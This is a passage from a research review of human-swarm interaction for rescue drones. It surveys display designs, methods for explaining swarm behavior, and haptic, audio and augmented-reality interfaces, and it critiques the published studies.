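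The companion analysis by Roundtree and colleagues compares the manual and distance-correcting algorithms on both displays. People answered more projection questions correctly with the distance-correcting algorithm, which let the swarm make its own decisions. They got 65.5% right, compared with 52.4% for the manual algorithm, when the display showed every drone, and 89.9% compared with 76.8% when it was abstract. But people who saw every drone answered 58.6% of perception questions correctly with the distance-correcting algorithm and 80.0% with the manual one. They may have noticed more with the manual algorithm because they had to direct everything themselves.

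People using the distance-correcting algorithm also told the swarm to abandon the best target more often. With the abstract display, the best target made up 43.6% of those they abandoned, compared with 21.0% in the manual version. Some of these commands may not have been mistakes, because participants had to keep two swarms from choosing the same target and may have given up a good target for one swarm to leave it for the other. Roundtree and colleagues concluded that no single combination of algorithm and display was the most transparent.

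### Progress bars and predicted effects

Roundtree and colleagues suggested putting a swarm's state and leading target on its icon to make the abstract display easier to read. "F8", for example, would mean that the swarm favors target 8. *Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations* (Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams, 2024) developed this idea into two new displays. Each hub has a vertical progress bar and the number of its most supported site. A yellow section of the bar grows with support for that site. When it reaches a dotted line at 50%, the drones start to commit, and an orange section grows as they do. The swarm moves when half of it has committed. A red X covers each abandoned site.

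Both displays also show the predicted effect of a command before the person sends it. The Simple version shows a check mark, a dash or a prohibition sign. The Informed version uses arrows and a shaded extension of the bar, and adds a blue bar showing how likely the swarm is to choose the most valuable site it has found.

The swarm committed at 50% support, up from 30% in 2020, and each "investigate" command added 20 drones, up from ten. A site with 42 supporters would therefore need three commands to reach more than 100 supporters.

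Twenty-five people used both new displays. Bhagat Smith and colleagues compared their results with the earlier data from Vanderbilt:

| | Simple | Informed | Abstract display from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best site chosen, all decisions | 89.0% | 89.7% | 88.4% |
| Best site chosen, hard decisions | 81.0% | 87.5% | 81.4% |
| Time per decision | 4.4 min | 4.4 min | 4.0 min |
| Best site's share of abandoned sites | 6.9% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
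| Right-clicks on sites | 12.5 | 11.2 | 82.4 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 63.8% | 64.4% | 89.9% |

The large drop in abandoned best sites suggests that the new displays prevented a common error, though the red X, the predictions and the changed task could all have contributed. People also opened far fewer windows. The difference in right-clicks may be smaller than it looks, because the old figure appears to cover a whole trial and the new figures only half a trial.

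Awareness scores fell in 2024, but the decisions and questions were also harder, so the two studies can't show whether awareness improved or declined. Each swarm in 2024 always had at least four sites to choose from, while in the earlier trials the number could shrink. For example, among the changes to the questions, the researchers replaced some yes-or-no questions, which people can guess correctly half the time, with questions about which swarm would reach the best site faster.

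The comparison between the two new displays is more reliable because the same people used both. The displays did not differ significantly in success or decision time. On hard decisions, people using the Informed version ended up with slightly more valuable sites (97.0 against 95.9) but abandoned the best site more often (14.3% against 6.5%). Showing more detail about the predicted effects had no clear overall benefit.

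The predictions came from a simple rule that Bhagat Smith and colleagues acknowledge may have been inaccurate. The Informed version assumes that the supporters of an abandoned site divide among the other sites in proportion to those sites' current support. Suppose the market square has 50 supporters, the school 20, and a sports field, the worst of the three, 14. If the supervisor abandons the sports field, under this rule ten of its supporters would move to the square and four to the school. The square would then have 60 supporters, enough for a 30% quorum, although the school is the better site. The Simple version bases its symbols on which sites have the highest and lowest values, so it would probably show a check mark for this command.

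### Stalled, split and premature decisions

None of these displays has a warning for a stalled decision. In the 2020 version, 100 drones in the "favoring" quadrant could all support one site or be evenly divided among four. The 2024 bar shows support for the leading site only, so a site with 45 supporters looks the same whether the runner-up has 44 or four. The supervisor may need to break a tie if the runner-up has 44, but can probably just wait if it has four.

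A swarm may be slow to decide because it is deadlocked or because it needs time to find a better site. The algorithm that Cody and colleagues adapted is designed to take longer when all the known sites are poor, so that the drones can keep looking. A progress bar alone would not explain why the swarm cannot agree. A display could help the supervisor tell the two cases apart by showing the two leading sites, their values, and how long their support has stayed level. A line such as "school 45, square 44, no change for two minutes" would fit beside the hub.

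If the swarm splits, a display that combines support across all the drones can hide two separate decisions. Suppose 60 of the 120 drones on one side of the river favor the school, and 50 of the 80 on the other side favor the square. The display shows the school at 30% and the square at 25%, so the swarm seems ready to commit to the school. But 63% of the smaller group favors the square, and that group may already be leaving for it. The display needs a separate bar for each group that has lost contact with the rest.

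In the 2020 experiments, a few drones sometimes missed their hub's move and kept visiting a target that the supervisor had told the swarm to abandon. Support for that target stayed above zero, which may have led people to repeat the command needlessly. Roundtree and colleagues recommend showing zero support once a swarm has abandoned a target, along with the number of lost drones. The supervisor would then know that the command had worked and that some drones were missing.

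A supervisor cannot reliably tell from a decision's speed whether it is premature. When the value-only swarm worked alone, its slower decisions were more often correct if the best site was far away, but less often correct if it was close. The supervisor needs to know whether the leading site is also the best one found so far. The Informed display makes this easy to check by showing the numbers of both sites on the hub. This may be why the success rate on hard decisions was higher with the Informed display than with the Simple version, although the difference was not significant.

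The warning also has to come early. The "abandon" command works on drones that favor a site, but Cody and colleagues do not say that it releases drones that have already committed. In the 2020 display, the blue outline appeared only when support passed 30%, just as the swarm was about to commit. A warning at 20% would give the supervisor more time to object. The display should also show how much of the area the drones have searched, because the best site found so far may not be good enough if they have covered only half of it.

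### When a push helps and when it biases the choice

Recruitment amplifies the supervisor's commands. Adding ten drones to a site with 20 supporters increases its recruitment rate by half, while adding ten to a site with 60 increases it by only a sixth. An early command therefore has more influence, but the supervisor also knows less then. In Cody's simulation, the drones assessed each site with an error of 10%, and a site's value appeared on the display after only two drones had assessed it, so a site worth 0.9 could easily look as good as one worth 1.0. The display could show the number of assessments behind each value, so that the supervisor would know when to wait for more.

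Roundtree and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that tested how much influence an operator should have. Operators placed beacons to attract support to particular places, and a ring around the hub showed which way the robots were heading. Less influence worked best when the information about the sites was reliable, and more worked best when it was inaccurate or incomplete. Cody's results fit this pattern, since frequent commands were associated with success on hard decisions only when the algorithm was biased.

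In all of these experiments, the best site was the one with the highest value in the simulation. A real supervisor may have a good reason to prefer another site, such as people trapped near the hospital. The Simple display would probably mark a push toward the hospital with a prohibition sign, because its markings are based on the swarm's own values. A message such as "lowers the chance of choosing the best landing surface" would describe the drawback of the push without implying that it was a mistake.

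## What do operators want a swarm to explain, and can it answer?

A display of the support for each site can warn the supervisor that the drones are about to choose the market square, but it can't show why they stopped short of the river or missed three survivors. Researchers have only recently begun to ask which explanations people want from a swarm.

### What 26 experts asked

In *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (2023), Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn asked 26 people who work on swarms about an imagined rescue mission. After a hurricane, drones search a settlement for survivors, assess their condition and advise where to send ground vehicles. The swarm suddenly stops on the way to its destination, and it fails to find all the casualties. The experts wrote down what might have caused each problem and what they would ask to debug it.

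Naiseh and colleagues sorted the answers into six categories and counted how often each came up.

| Category | Explanations | Questions | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 24 | 18 | What percentage of the robots agree? |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 | Is the route free of collisions? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | How accurately do the robots exchange information? |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | What are the limits of the sensors? |
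| Scheduling | 14 | 8 | Why does this group of robots have this task? |
| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 | How did the designers choose the swarm's size? |

Communication and hardware make up 35 of the 100 explanations but only 11 of the 57 questions, so the experts suspected these causes more often than they asked about them. An interface that only answers questions could therefore leave out a likely cause, so it should probably report bad links and sensors automatically.

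Many of the questions, such as "How many robots detected the casualties?", did not ask for a reason. A good display could already show that number. Other questions compared alternatives, such as why one group of robots suited a task better than another, or what would happen if they swapped tasks.

The experts gave contradictory explanations for the stop. One thought the drones were charging their batteries as planned, another that they were avoiding obstacles, and a third that the faster drones were waiting for the slower ones. None could be right or wrong, because the stop was imagined and had no actual cause. The survey therefore shows which explanations experts find plausible, but not which would help a supervisor get a real swarm moving.

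Twenty of the 26 respondents were researchers, lecturers or PhD students, and they answered an online questionnaire while not running a mission. A supervisor in the middle of a rescue may ask different questions. The survey was also meant to cover only swarms whose robots have no explicit goals or plans of their own. But respondents often mentioned planned routes and assigned tasks, so some of the categories may fit a centrally planned fleet better than a swarm in the strict sense.

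The experts also described three difficulties in producing explanations:

- Explanations take time to compute and to read. One expert warned that reading one in an emergency could delay the operator's reaction.
- The work grows quickly with the number of robots. Experts wanted tools that summarize the robots' separate explanations.
- Missing or outdated information makes it hard to give a true and complete explanation. One expert suggested hiding explanations that no longer match the swarm's current state.

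It may be better to show each explanation with the age of its data than to hide explanations based on old data, which would leave a supervisor on a poor link with nothing. The University of Southampton's *XHS* project aims to build a system that judges how critical a situation is and decides what to display, how, when and why.

### What professionals asked for

The hurricane mission came from a three-hour online workshop that Clark, Naiseh and colleagues describe in *Industry Led Use-Case Development for Human-Swarm Operations*. The 11 participants develop, operate or manage unmanned vehicles at defense and maritime organizations. Working in three groups, they designed three missions, which the researchers merged into one.

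In the merged mission, two people work with the swarm. An operator directs the drones and needs to know their locations, current tasks and next intentions, as well as the state of their batteries, links and airframes. An analyst decides which casualties to rescue first and needs their locations, images of the scene, and a log of what the swarm has done. Both need to know how uncertain the information is. If communication fails, the drones fall back on behavior the operator set in advance.

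Nearly everything on this list concerns the swarm's state, its next actions or the uncertainty in its reports, and very little concerns the reasons for its behavior. Prearranged behavior also reduces the need for explanations. An operator who knows that a drone will patrol its last area after losing contact doesn't have to ask why it is circling there.

The workshop provides only indirect evidence about explanations, because its tasks covered the mission, its limits and trust, and nobody tried out an explanation. It also isn't independent of the survey: both use the same scenario, and all three survey authors worked on the workshop.

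A much larger collection of questions, about household robots, also suggests that people often want facts more than reasons. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,893 questions from 100 people who had watched short videos or read reports of robots doing chores. The most common questions (21.4%) were about details of what the robot did. Participants rated questions about how a robot would handle difficult situations among the most important, and why-questions second to last. Novices asked more about simple facts than people experienced with robots, who asked more about how the robot makes decisions. A newly trained rescue supervisor may likewise want to know different things than the experts in the swarm survey did.

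### Building an answer from the robots' logs

The simplest way to explain a swarm's behavior is to collect a reason from every robot, but 200 drones could all give much the same reason, such as "my neighbors turned". Naiseh and colleagues describe an experiment by Mualla and others that compared no explanations, detailed explanations from every agent, and a filtered selection. People liked the filtered version best, and it led to more trust and better understanding. However, a filter can only choose among individual reasons, so it can't supply a group-level reason that no robot gave. It might also discard an unusual but important report.

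*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) instead combines the logs into a single record of the group. The simulated agents learned their behavior by trial and error, and each acts only on what it can observe nearby. The software joins the agents' lists of completed tasks wherever agents shared a task, and it orders two tasks only when the logs establish which came first.

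Suppose drone A inspects the bridge and then inspects the school together with drone B, while drone C inspects the dam. The combined record shows that the bridge was inspected before the school, but not where the dam fits in that order, because the drones have no shared clock. After comparing many such records, the software could answer "When do A and B inspect the school?" with "The bridge must be inspected first. The dam may also need to be."

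In a simulated rescue with nine agents and seven tasks, explanations of this kind contained nine definite conditions and two possible ones, while merging the agents' separate explanations gave 54 conditions. In a smaller rescue scenario, 21 people used both kinds of explanation to predict what the agents would do. They were right significantly more often with explanations from the combined record on all three types of question: when agents do a task, why they don't, and what they do next.

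The method is less informative when agents work very independently. In a simulated warehouse, it found no definite conditions and 153 possible ones. The order of events also doesn't establish a cause. The drones may always inspect the bridge before the school only because the bridge is closer to the launch site. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) notes that the same team's earlier method describes likely paths rather than what happened in a particular run. A supervisor who asks why the swarm has just stopped needs an answer about that run.

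Another approach is to compare the robots' plan with an alternative. *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning* (Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype for questions such as "Why does this robot take the left route and not the right one?" The prototype replans with the robot forced onto the right-hand route and, if the new plan has a higher cost, gives that as the explanation. A second prototype finds how much priority the robot would need for the right-hand route to become the best choice.

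Brandao and colleagues interviewed four experts and collected questionnaires from ten, covering fields such as warehouses, mining and computer games. Several experts wanted explanations that describe a chain of events, for example that one robot's wait delays a second robot, which delays a third.

If a planner chose the route by comparing alternatives on a measure such as travel time, that comparison explains the choice. In a swarm in the strict sense, no computer makes that comparison. Even if the route to the right would have taken longer, the drones went left because each one followed local rules and responded to its neighbors.

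### Why did the swarm stop?

A counterfactual replay looks for a cause by simulating the event again with one factor changed. Suppose the 200 drones stop on their way to the hospital. Five are caught in a power line but still transmitting, there is smoke ahead, and 30 drones have low batteries. The control station could investigate as follows:

1. It loads the drones' recorded positions, headings and commands from one minute before the stop.
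2. It simulates the next few minutes 100 times without changing anything. It needs many runs because sensing and motion involve chance.
3. It changes one factor, runs the simulation another 100 times, and then does the same for each of the other factors.

Suppose these are the results:

| Change | Runs in which the swarm stops |
|---|---|
| None | 94 of 100 |
| All batteries full | 93 of 100 |
| No smoke | 91 of 100 |
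| Five trapped drones removed | 12 of 100 |

The supervisor could then read: "The swarm probably stopped because drones stayed close to five trapped neighbors. Without those five, it stopped in 12 of 100 simulated runs instead of 94." This answer describes the group and suggests making the other drones ignore the trapped ones. If the swarm then moves on, the explanation has support from real drones as well as simulated ones.

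Changing one factor at a time can miss a cause when another factor would have had the same effect. If the smoke and the trapped drones could each have stopped the swarm on their own, it would still stop with either one removed, and neither would appear to matter until the station removed both. But testing every combination soon becomes impractical. There are 19,900 pairs among 200 drones, so removing each pair in turn would take almost two million runs. The station therefore needs a short list of likely causes, and the six categories from the experts' survey would be a reasonable place to start.

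The simulation also has to model correctly how the drones influence one another. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) notes that different rules can produce similar group patterns, so reproducing a pattern does not prove that a model has the right mechanism. If the drones rarely stopped in the unchanged simulation, the model would be missing something. Stopping in 94 of 100 runs is encouraging, but the simulated drones could still be stopping for a different reason than the real ones. Any drones that were not reporting before the stop would add uncertainty.

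In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose which changes to test. It could add or remove a vehicle, or make one act differently, and it saw each result before choosing the next test. They tried this with five language models on ten driving scenarios, each with at most five vehicles. Another language model scored the explanations from 1 to 5 against causal accounts the researchers had written. Average correctness rose for all five models, in one case from 3.59 to 4.23.

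These gains may be overstated. The reported scores are for the best explanation from up to ten rounds, chosen partly by its correctness score, while a model without the simulator had only one attempt. A supervisor would have no expert account to help pick the best round. Gyevnár and colleagues also say it is unclear how the method would scale to many more agents.

### Questioning a swarm in ordinary language

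Language models could let a supervisor use these methods by typing or speaking a question. Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2026), in *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms*, expect people to ask about a swarm's collective state in this way. Explaining a swarm depends on connecting individual behavior to the collective outcome, and they warn that such models typically have no training in this.

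Most systems built so far use language to command the swarm, not to explain it. With *SwarmChat*, by Eumi, Abbass and Marcus (2025), a person enters keywords such as "move" and "patrol", chooses from four suggested commands, and sends one to any of three small wheeled robots. The robots report whether they have carried it out, but the system gives the person no way to ask why they did something. Its "satisfaction" levels come from a formula, and Eumi and colleagues leave large user studies to future work. In one example, the command was "run right" and the part of the system that identifies the user's intent reported "Patrol mode activated".

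Newer systems handle larger missions, but their tests also measure how well the robots carry out instructions:

- Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, had one operator supervise 40 simulated robots. They measured completed tasks, the quality of the plans, and the operator's interventions and stress.
- Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, tested six language models on four simulated drone missions that users described in ordinary language.
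- *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns one instruction into a reconnaissance mission, and its drones located the incident in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions.

These are useful results, but a system could complete every mission and still give a false reason when the drones stop.

*LLM2Swarm*, the 2024 project in which simulated robots detected a peer with a faulty sensor, comes closer to answering questions. When a person sends an "Inform" prompt, one robot's language model summarizes the swarm's activity and results so far. The summary was correct in the published demonstration. If a swarm split into separate groups, the answer could depend on which robot received the prompt, because the groups would have exchanged different messages.

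In another demonstration, the researchers disabled every robot's wheels. The language models detected that the coordinates were not changing and suggested a problem with movement or with the sensor readings. This test is close to asking why the swarm stopped, and the researchers knew the true cause. But the answer did not identify which of the two problems had occurred, and the robots had been prompted to discuss anything unusual.

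The project also tested whether a language model could judge a swarm's behavior from video. The model described robots moving at random as flocking successfully. People in Walker's experiment also had trouble recognizing when a swarm had no organized behavior. Current models may do better than the one tested in 2024, but a supervisor who asks "Is the swarm flocking?" needs to know how often the model wrongly answers yes.

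### Are the answers true?

No published study appears to have let operators question a swarm through a language model and then compared the answers with the known causes of the swarm's behavior. The demonstration with disabled wheels comes closest, but it is a single example. Gyevnár and colleagues checked explanations against causal accounts, but for a few cars rather than a swarm. Explanations helped participants in Boggess and colleagues' experiment make better predictions, which shows that the explanations were informative but not that they identified causes.

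Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to a robot's logs may make up an answer. Some researchers therefore connect the model to what the robot has stored. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), for example, uses a structured record of a robot's knowledge. Logs alone would give less protection with a swarm, because a model could report all 200 drones' logs accurately and still invent the connection between them.

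False answers matter more if people tend to believe them, and an experiment on drone security suggests they do. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with experience of AI to check 20 alerts about possible attacks on a drone network, in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. The software's verdict was right for 14 alerts and wrong for six. One group saw only the verdicts, another also had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a language model that drew on the same evidence as the dashboard.

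| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Keeping a correct first judgment when the software was wrong | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Someone who accepted every verdict from the software would have been right 70% of the time, almost exactly the chat group's score. People in that group usually gave up a correct judgment when the software contradicted it. The dashboard group did so somewhat less often, but the published tests compare all three groups at once, so the difference between chat and dashboard is less certain than the difference between either and no explanation. The task also involved individual alerts, not swarm behavior.

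A swarm interface could make its answers easier to check by showing the evidence beside them. For the stopped drones, it would mark the five trapped ones on the map, show the results of the replay with and without them, and show how many drones had reported recently. Researchers could test such an interface by planting known faults in a simulated swarm and scoring its answers against them. Some of the faults should leave no trace in the logs, so that the only correct answer is that the cause is unknown.

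## Do touch, sound and immersive views help people sense a swarm?

The supervisor of the rescue drones may be searching a camera image for survivors when the swarm begins to split on another screen. Because two visual tasks interfere with each other, engineers have tried to convey some information about the swarm through touch and sound. Others still rely on vision but use headsets or tablets to show the robots in a three-dimensional scene.

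Some of these interfaces convey what the swarm is doing, while others only give people a new way to send commands. Words such as "haptic" (using touch), "multimodal" and "immersive" can describe either kind, so a good result for such an interface doesn't always mean that people sensed the swarm better.

### Feeling the shape of a team

In *Haptic Shape-Based Management of Robot Teams in Cordon and Patrol*, McDonald, Colton and colleagues tested whether people at Brigham Young University could manage ten simulated robots partly by feel. Participants moved a cursor on a map where the robots surrounded buildings, using the handle of a desktop device that can push back against the hand.

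The software treats the ring of robots as modeling clay. It places overlapping virtual spheres on the robots and in the gaps between them, and when the cursor sinks into some of the spheres, they push the handle back:

f = −Σ kₙ eₙ

Here eₙ is an arrow showing how far the cursor has sunk into sphere n, and kₙ is the stiffness of that sphere. A person can feel the outline of the team without looking at it by running the cursor along the spheres. In another mode, the clay gives way under a firm push, and the robots move into the new shape. While the team travels, a springlike force pulls the handle toward the team's center. The direction of the pull shows where the team is, and its strength shows how far away.

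Nineteen people each completed four six-minute sessions, with and without force feedback, in easy and hard settings. They used a team of robots to find hidden points, which were arranged in groups of up to three. The robots had to detect every point in a group within a short time, so the team's shape mattered. The hard setting had more points to find in the same time. Participants saw the team on one monitor and its sensor readings on another, and they also answered messages.

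Force feedback significantly improved the search in the hard setting. In the easy setting, people found about 5 percentage points more of the hidden points with it, but the difference was not significant. Workload in the hard setting was about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale with the feedback, which was also not significant. Situation awareness did not differ significantly, and people did not answer the messages any better.

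McDonald and colleagues think people could watch the sensor readings while feeling the team's shape. They also suggest the force helped people move the cursor to the team quickly before reshaping it, which would make the force an aid to giving commands. The results can't distinguish between these explanations. The benefit also depends on the use of two monitors, which was meant to imitate a supervisor whose eyes are busy. A single screen with the readings drawn over the robots might have helped as much.

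In a follow-up, seven people used the force feedback with and without a view of the robots' positions. Their scores without the view were within 2% of their scores with it in the easy setting, and within 6% in the hard one. This is encouraging for a supervisor who has to look away, but the researchers did no statistical analysis. Participants also still needed the sensor readings for the task, and the locations of those readings may have revealed roughly where the robots were.

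### Forces from obstacles

Force feedback can also convey the swarm's surroundings. *Using Haptic Feedback in Human Robotic Swarms Interaction* (Nunnally, Walker and colleagues, 2013) added force feedback to a visual display of a swarm, which improved performance in some environments and made no difference in others. *Using Coverage for Measuring the Effect of Haptic Feedback* (Nunnally, Walker and colleagues, 2013) found that operators covered a significantly larger area with force feedback in all but one environment.

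The team concluded that the feedback did not harm performance in any environment, though the experiments may have missed a small harm. *Using haptic feedback in human swarm interaction* (Nunnally, Walker and colleagues, 2015), a later chapter on two studies, reports that people did best when they could both see and feel the forces from obstacles.

The drones' supervisor would learn from such a force that a building is close, which helps with steering between rooftops. The supervisor would learn much less about whether the drones agree on a heading or support the market square as a base.

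### Vibrations that carry the swarm's state

Tsykunov, Agishev and colleagues (2019), in *SwarmTouch*, built a glove that conveys the state of the group itself, through a small vibrating motor on each fingertip. It uses three signals:

- The strength of the vibration shows the spacing of the drones. When they are far apart, the outer fingers vibrate more strongly than the middle one.
- The order of the vibrations shows how the spacing is changing. They run from the middle finger outward when the drones are moving apart, and inward when they are moving together.
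- A sweep across the hand from one side to the other shows that the group's center has drifted left or right of its course.

After five to ten minutes of training, 22 people each felt 64 patterns and identified 76.8% of them correctly. They recognized drift more than 95% of the time. Their accuracy for the other patterns depended on the spacing:

| Spacing of the drones | Moving apart | Moving together |
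|---|---|---|
| Extended | 90% | 93% |
| Regular | 76% | 69% |
| Contracted | 53% | 40% |

People did worst when the drones were already close together and getting closer, which is when a collision is most likely. They nearly always felt that the drones were getting closer, but in 48% of these trials they thought the spacing was still regular. A designer could keep the direction signal and replace the weak vibration for "contracted" with a much more distinct warning.

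The vibration patterns lasted up to a second, and people took another 3.5 seconds on average to answer. A rescue drone flying at 10 meters a second would travel more than 35 meters in that time. Vibrations that take this long to feel and answer are better suited to signaling lasting conditions, such as a split swarm, than near collisions.

Tsykunov and colleagues then tried the glove with three real drones in a room 5 meters on each side. In preliminary flights with both sight and vibration, people relied only on sight, so the main experiment compared flying by touch alone with flying by sight alone. It used four simpler patterns, which eight people had identified correctly in all 160 trials.

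Six people guided the drones through a maze, and touch alone was enough to finish it. But with touch, the drones averaged 0.08 meters a second over a 6.0-meter path, compared with 0.23 meters a second over 3.8 meters with sight. At those averages, a flight took about 75 seconds by touch and 16 by sight. Everyone flew by touch first, so practice may explain part of the gap.

In these flights the vibrations showed people which way to move their hand, because the researchers expected the drift of the swarm's center to confuse people when drones passed an obstacle on both sides. The flights therefore show that people can follow steering advice through their fingertips, but they are weaker evidence that people can work out what the swarm is doing from its raw state.

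A glove doesn't need more signals as the swarm grows, so in principle it could summarize 200 drones as easily as three. But like other short summaries, it can hide the cause of a change. The glove would give the same sweep whether wind pushed the swarm's center off course or a group of drones shifted the center by breaking away around a building. Adding a vibration for the number of separate groups would distinguish the two.

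Tsykunov and colleagues also describe a wearable device by Aggravi and others that squeezes the wearer to convey the connectivity of ten simulated drones and also gives cues about which way to go. The device improved almost every measure in the experiment. It is close to what the rescue supervisor needs, although the navigation cues may have caused much of the improvement.

Touch is most likely to help when the supervisor can't see well. In *Full-Body Haptic Cueing for Augmented Operator Perception* (2026), pilots fly a simulated drone swarm through a slalom in virtual reality, in good and poor visibility, each with and without vibrations on the body. This design can separate how much vibration helps as a substitute for sight from how much it helps as an addition to it.

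### Sounds and combined cues

Supervisors can hear a sound whichever screen they are looking at, and can feel a vibration even in a noisy control room. Haas's *Integrating Auditory Warnings with Tactile Cues in Multimodal Displays for Challenging Environments* describes US Army research on using sound and vibration together to warn robot operators of hazards and keep them aware of where things are.

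The Army also developed such displays to convey the status of a swarm escorting a convoy, as described in *Effective robot team control methodologies for battlefield applications* (Fields, Haas and colleagues, 2009). In tests of the project's multimodal displays, people identified the signals almost perfectly, responded faster and reported a lower workload. These are good results for alerts, but a supervisor who feels the signal for "split" still has to find out where the missing drones are.

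The convoy project also tracked measures that an alert could usefully convey. In its second year, described in *Extreme Scalability* (Haas, Fields and colleagues, 2010), simulated robots formed a ring around the convoy. The software tracked the largest gap in the ring and the numbers of robots guarding and exploring. If fewer than ten robots were on guard, the swarm reassigned explorers to guard. A gap that stays open after this correction would be a good reason for a sound or vibration, because the swarm has failed to close it by itself.

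Vibration may be the better choice for getting attention. In another Army simulation, soldiers searched for targets while robots occasionally requested help through a visual sign, three-dimensional sound or vibration. The soldiers responded fastest to vibration and rated their workload lowest with it. They responded no faster to sound than to the visual sign, and rated their workload highest with sound.

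Sonification goes further than an alert by turning changing data into sound that a person can follow continuously. *SonOpt* (2022) describes how Tavares and Godoy turned the speed, alignment and diversity of particles into sound in particle swarm optimization, a search method in which many candidate solutions, the particles, move through a space somewhat like a flock. The same approach could convey the drones' polarization, for example with a steady tone that becomes rough when their headings diverge.

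*The Ballad of the Bots* (2024) tested two sets of sounds with people who operated a team of robots through an immersive view. It measured task performance and workload, and describes sonification as underexplored in human-robot interaction. Sonification would be hard to use in a rescue control room, where a continuous tone would compete with radio calls and conversation.

### Drawing states over the real robots

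Augmented reality adds graphics to a view of the real world, through a headset or a tablet's camera. *ARTOO-DARTU* (2026) applies it to a single wheeled robot in a warehouse task. A person wearing a headset sees a sphere around the robot, the robot's intended path, and small symbols for particular parts of its internal state. A thought bubble describes the whole state in words.

This works for one robot because the software can draw its path and state. For a swarm, the software would first have to compute the group's direction or its choice of base. It could then draw the result, perhaps as a single arrow or label above the drones.

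Augmented reality of this kind also requires the person to be near the robots, so it could help a rescuer standing under the drones more than a supervisor several kilometers away. Wattearachchi and colleagues class it as proximal interaction, and virtual reality and ordinary screens as remote interaction. A swarm can also display its state without a headset. In *On the design and usability of expressive robot swarms for multi-human-swarm interaction*, Alhafnawi built up to 100 small wheeled robots with touchscreens for group activities.

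*Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (Patel, Xu and Pinciroli, 2019) describes an augmented-reality tablet app that lets people direct robots as a group or individually. The app uses the tablet's camera to recognize the robots and the object they have to move, and draws a virtual copy over each. Dragging the virtual object sets a goal position for the whole group, and the robots surround the real object and push it there. Dragging a virtual robot moves that robot alone or assigns it to another object.

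Ten people used robots to move an object to a goal region with two sets of controls. When they could control only individual robots (up to four), they needed a median of 52 interactions, and one person needed 118. When they could also drag the object, the median was one interaction and the maximum was eight. Participants also reported a lower mental load when they had both kinds of control.

In the earlier experiment with 32 participants, placing beacons in the environment worked worse than commanding selected robots. Patel and colleagues suspected that this depended on the task, and their result supports this. A person can show where an object should go by moving it, but it is less obvious where to put a beacon so that robots spread out and stay connected.

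Both conditions used the same augmented reality app, so the experiment compares ways of giving commands. It doesn't show that augmented reality helped people understand the robots better than a normal screen would. The drop from 52 interactions to one is partly a result of the design, because the robots took over the pushing.

The hardware limits this approach. The app could track five flat markers and two objects at once, and it could recognize a marker 20 centimeters wide from about 2 meters away. The system also relied on ten fixed cameras to track the robots' actual positions and a central computer to generate their motion goals, which a swarm flying over a damaged town would not have.

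### A miniature town on the table

For a remote swarm, a headset can show a model of the place where the robots are. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a mixed-reality "sandtable", a miniature city that appears in the supervisor's room. Small drones fly around its buildings. Colors show their status, lines show their routes, and dots show the surfaces they have scanned. The supervisor can walk around the model, turn it or zoom in. The system also provides a flat map, a text list of drones and audio alerts. Xu and colleagues chose mixed reality partly because full virtual reality can cut people off from their surroundings.

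Six experienced drone pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones that inspected five buildings for seven minutes. The researchers paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked questions.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
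| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that awareness declines beyond about ten drones. But awareness of the drones' status had already fallen by a quarter at ten and hardly changed between ten and fifteen. With only six pilots and widely varying scores, the experiment can't locate the limit precisely.

Output per drone may also have fallen because some drones probably had little left to do near the end, as the fifteen drones inspected about 480 of the 532 points.

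One score improved with fleet size, from 0.65 with five drones to 0.80 with fifteen. It measured how well pilots could say which buildings had drones working on them. Xu and colleagues credit the scanned dots for the improvement. The question may also have become easier, since fifteen drones are likely to be spread across most of the five buildings at once.

The pilots' comments are more useful to a designer than the scores. Pilots used the miniature most, but looked at the flat map when they were disoriented and at the list when an alert came. Some had trouble selecting a moving drone in a dense group. An early version automatically followed the selected drone, and pilots lost track of the rest of the fleet, so the researchers replaced the automatic following with a gentler zoom. Two pilots asked for a way to monitor and command several drones as a group.

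A three-dimensional view did not remove the need for summaries. It probably helps most where height matters, as when drones fly between buildings, and less when the supervisor only needs to know which districts the swarm has searched. *FleetScape* had no flat-screen condition to test this. Its miniature could show each drone's next destination because a central program planned the routes, but a swarm in the strict sense has no such routes.

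### Better control without a better view

Much of the newest work is about giving commands to swarms. Haas and colleagues were already studying this in 2010, when 12 Marines used speech and touch to place targets and waypoints on a map that showed the whole swarm as one red circle. Seven of the 12 nearly always spoke before they touched the screen. This is useful for designing the controls but doesn't show whether the Marines understood the swarm.

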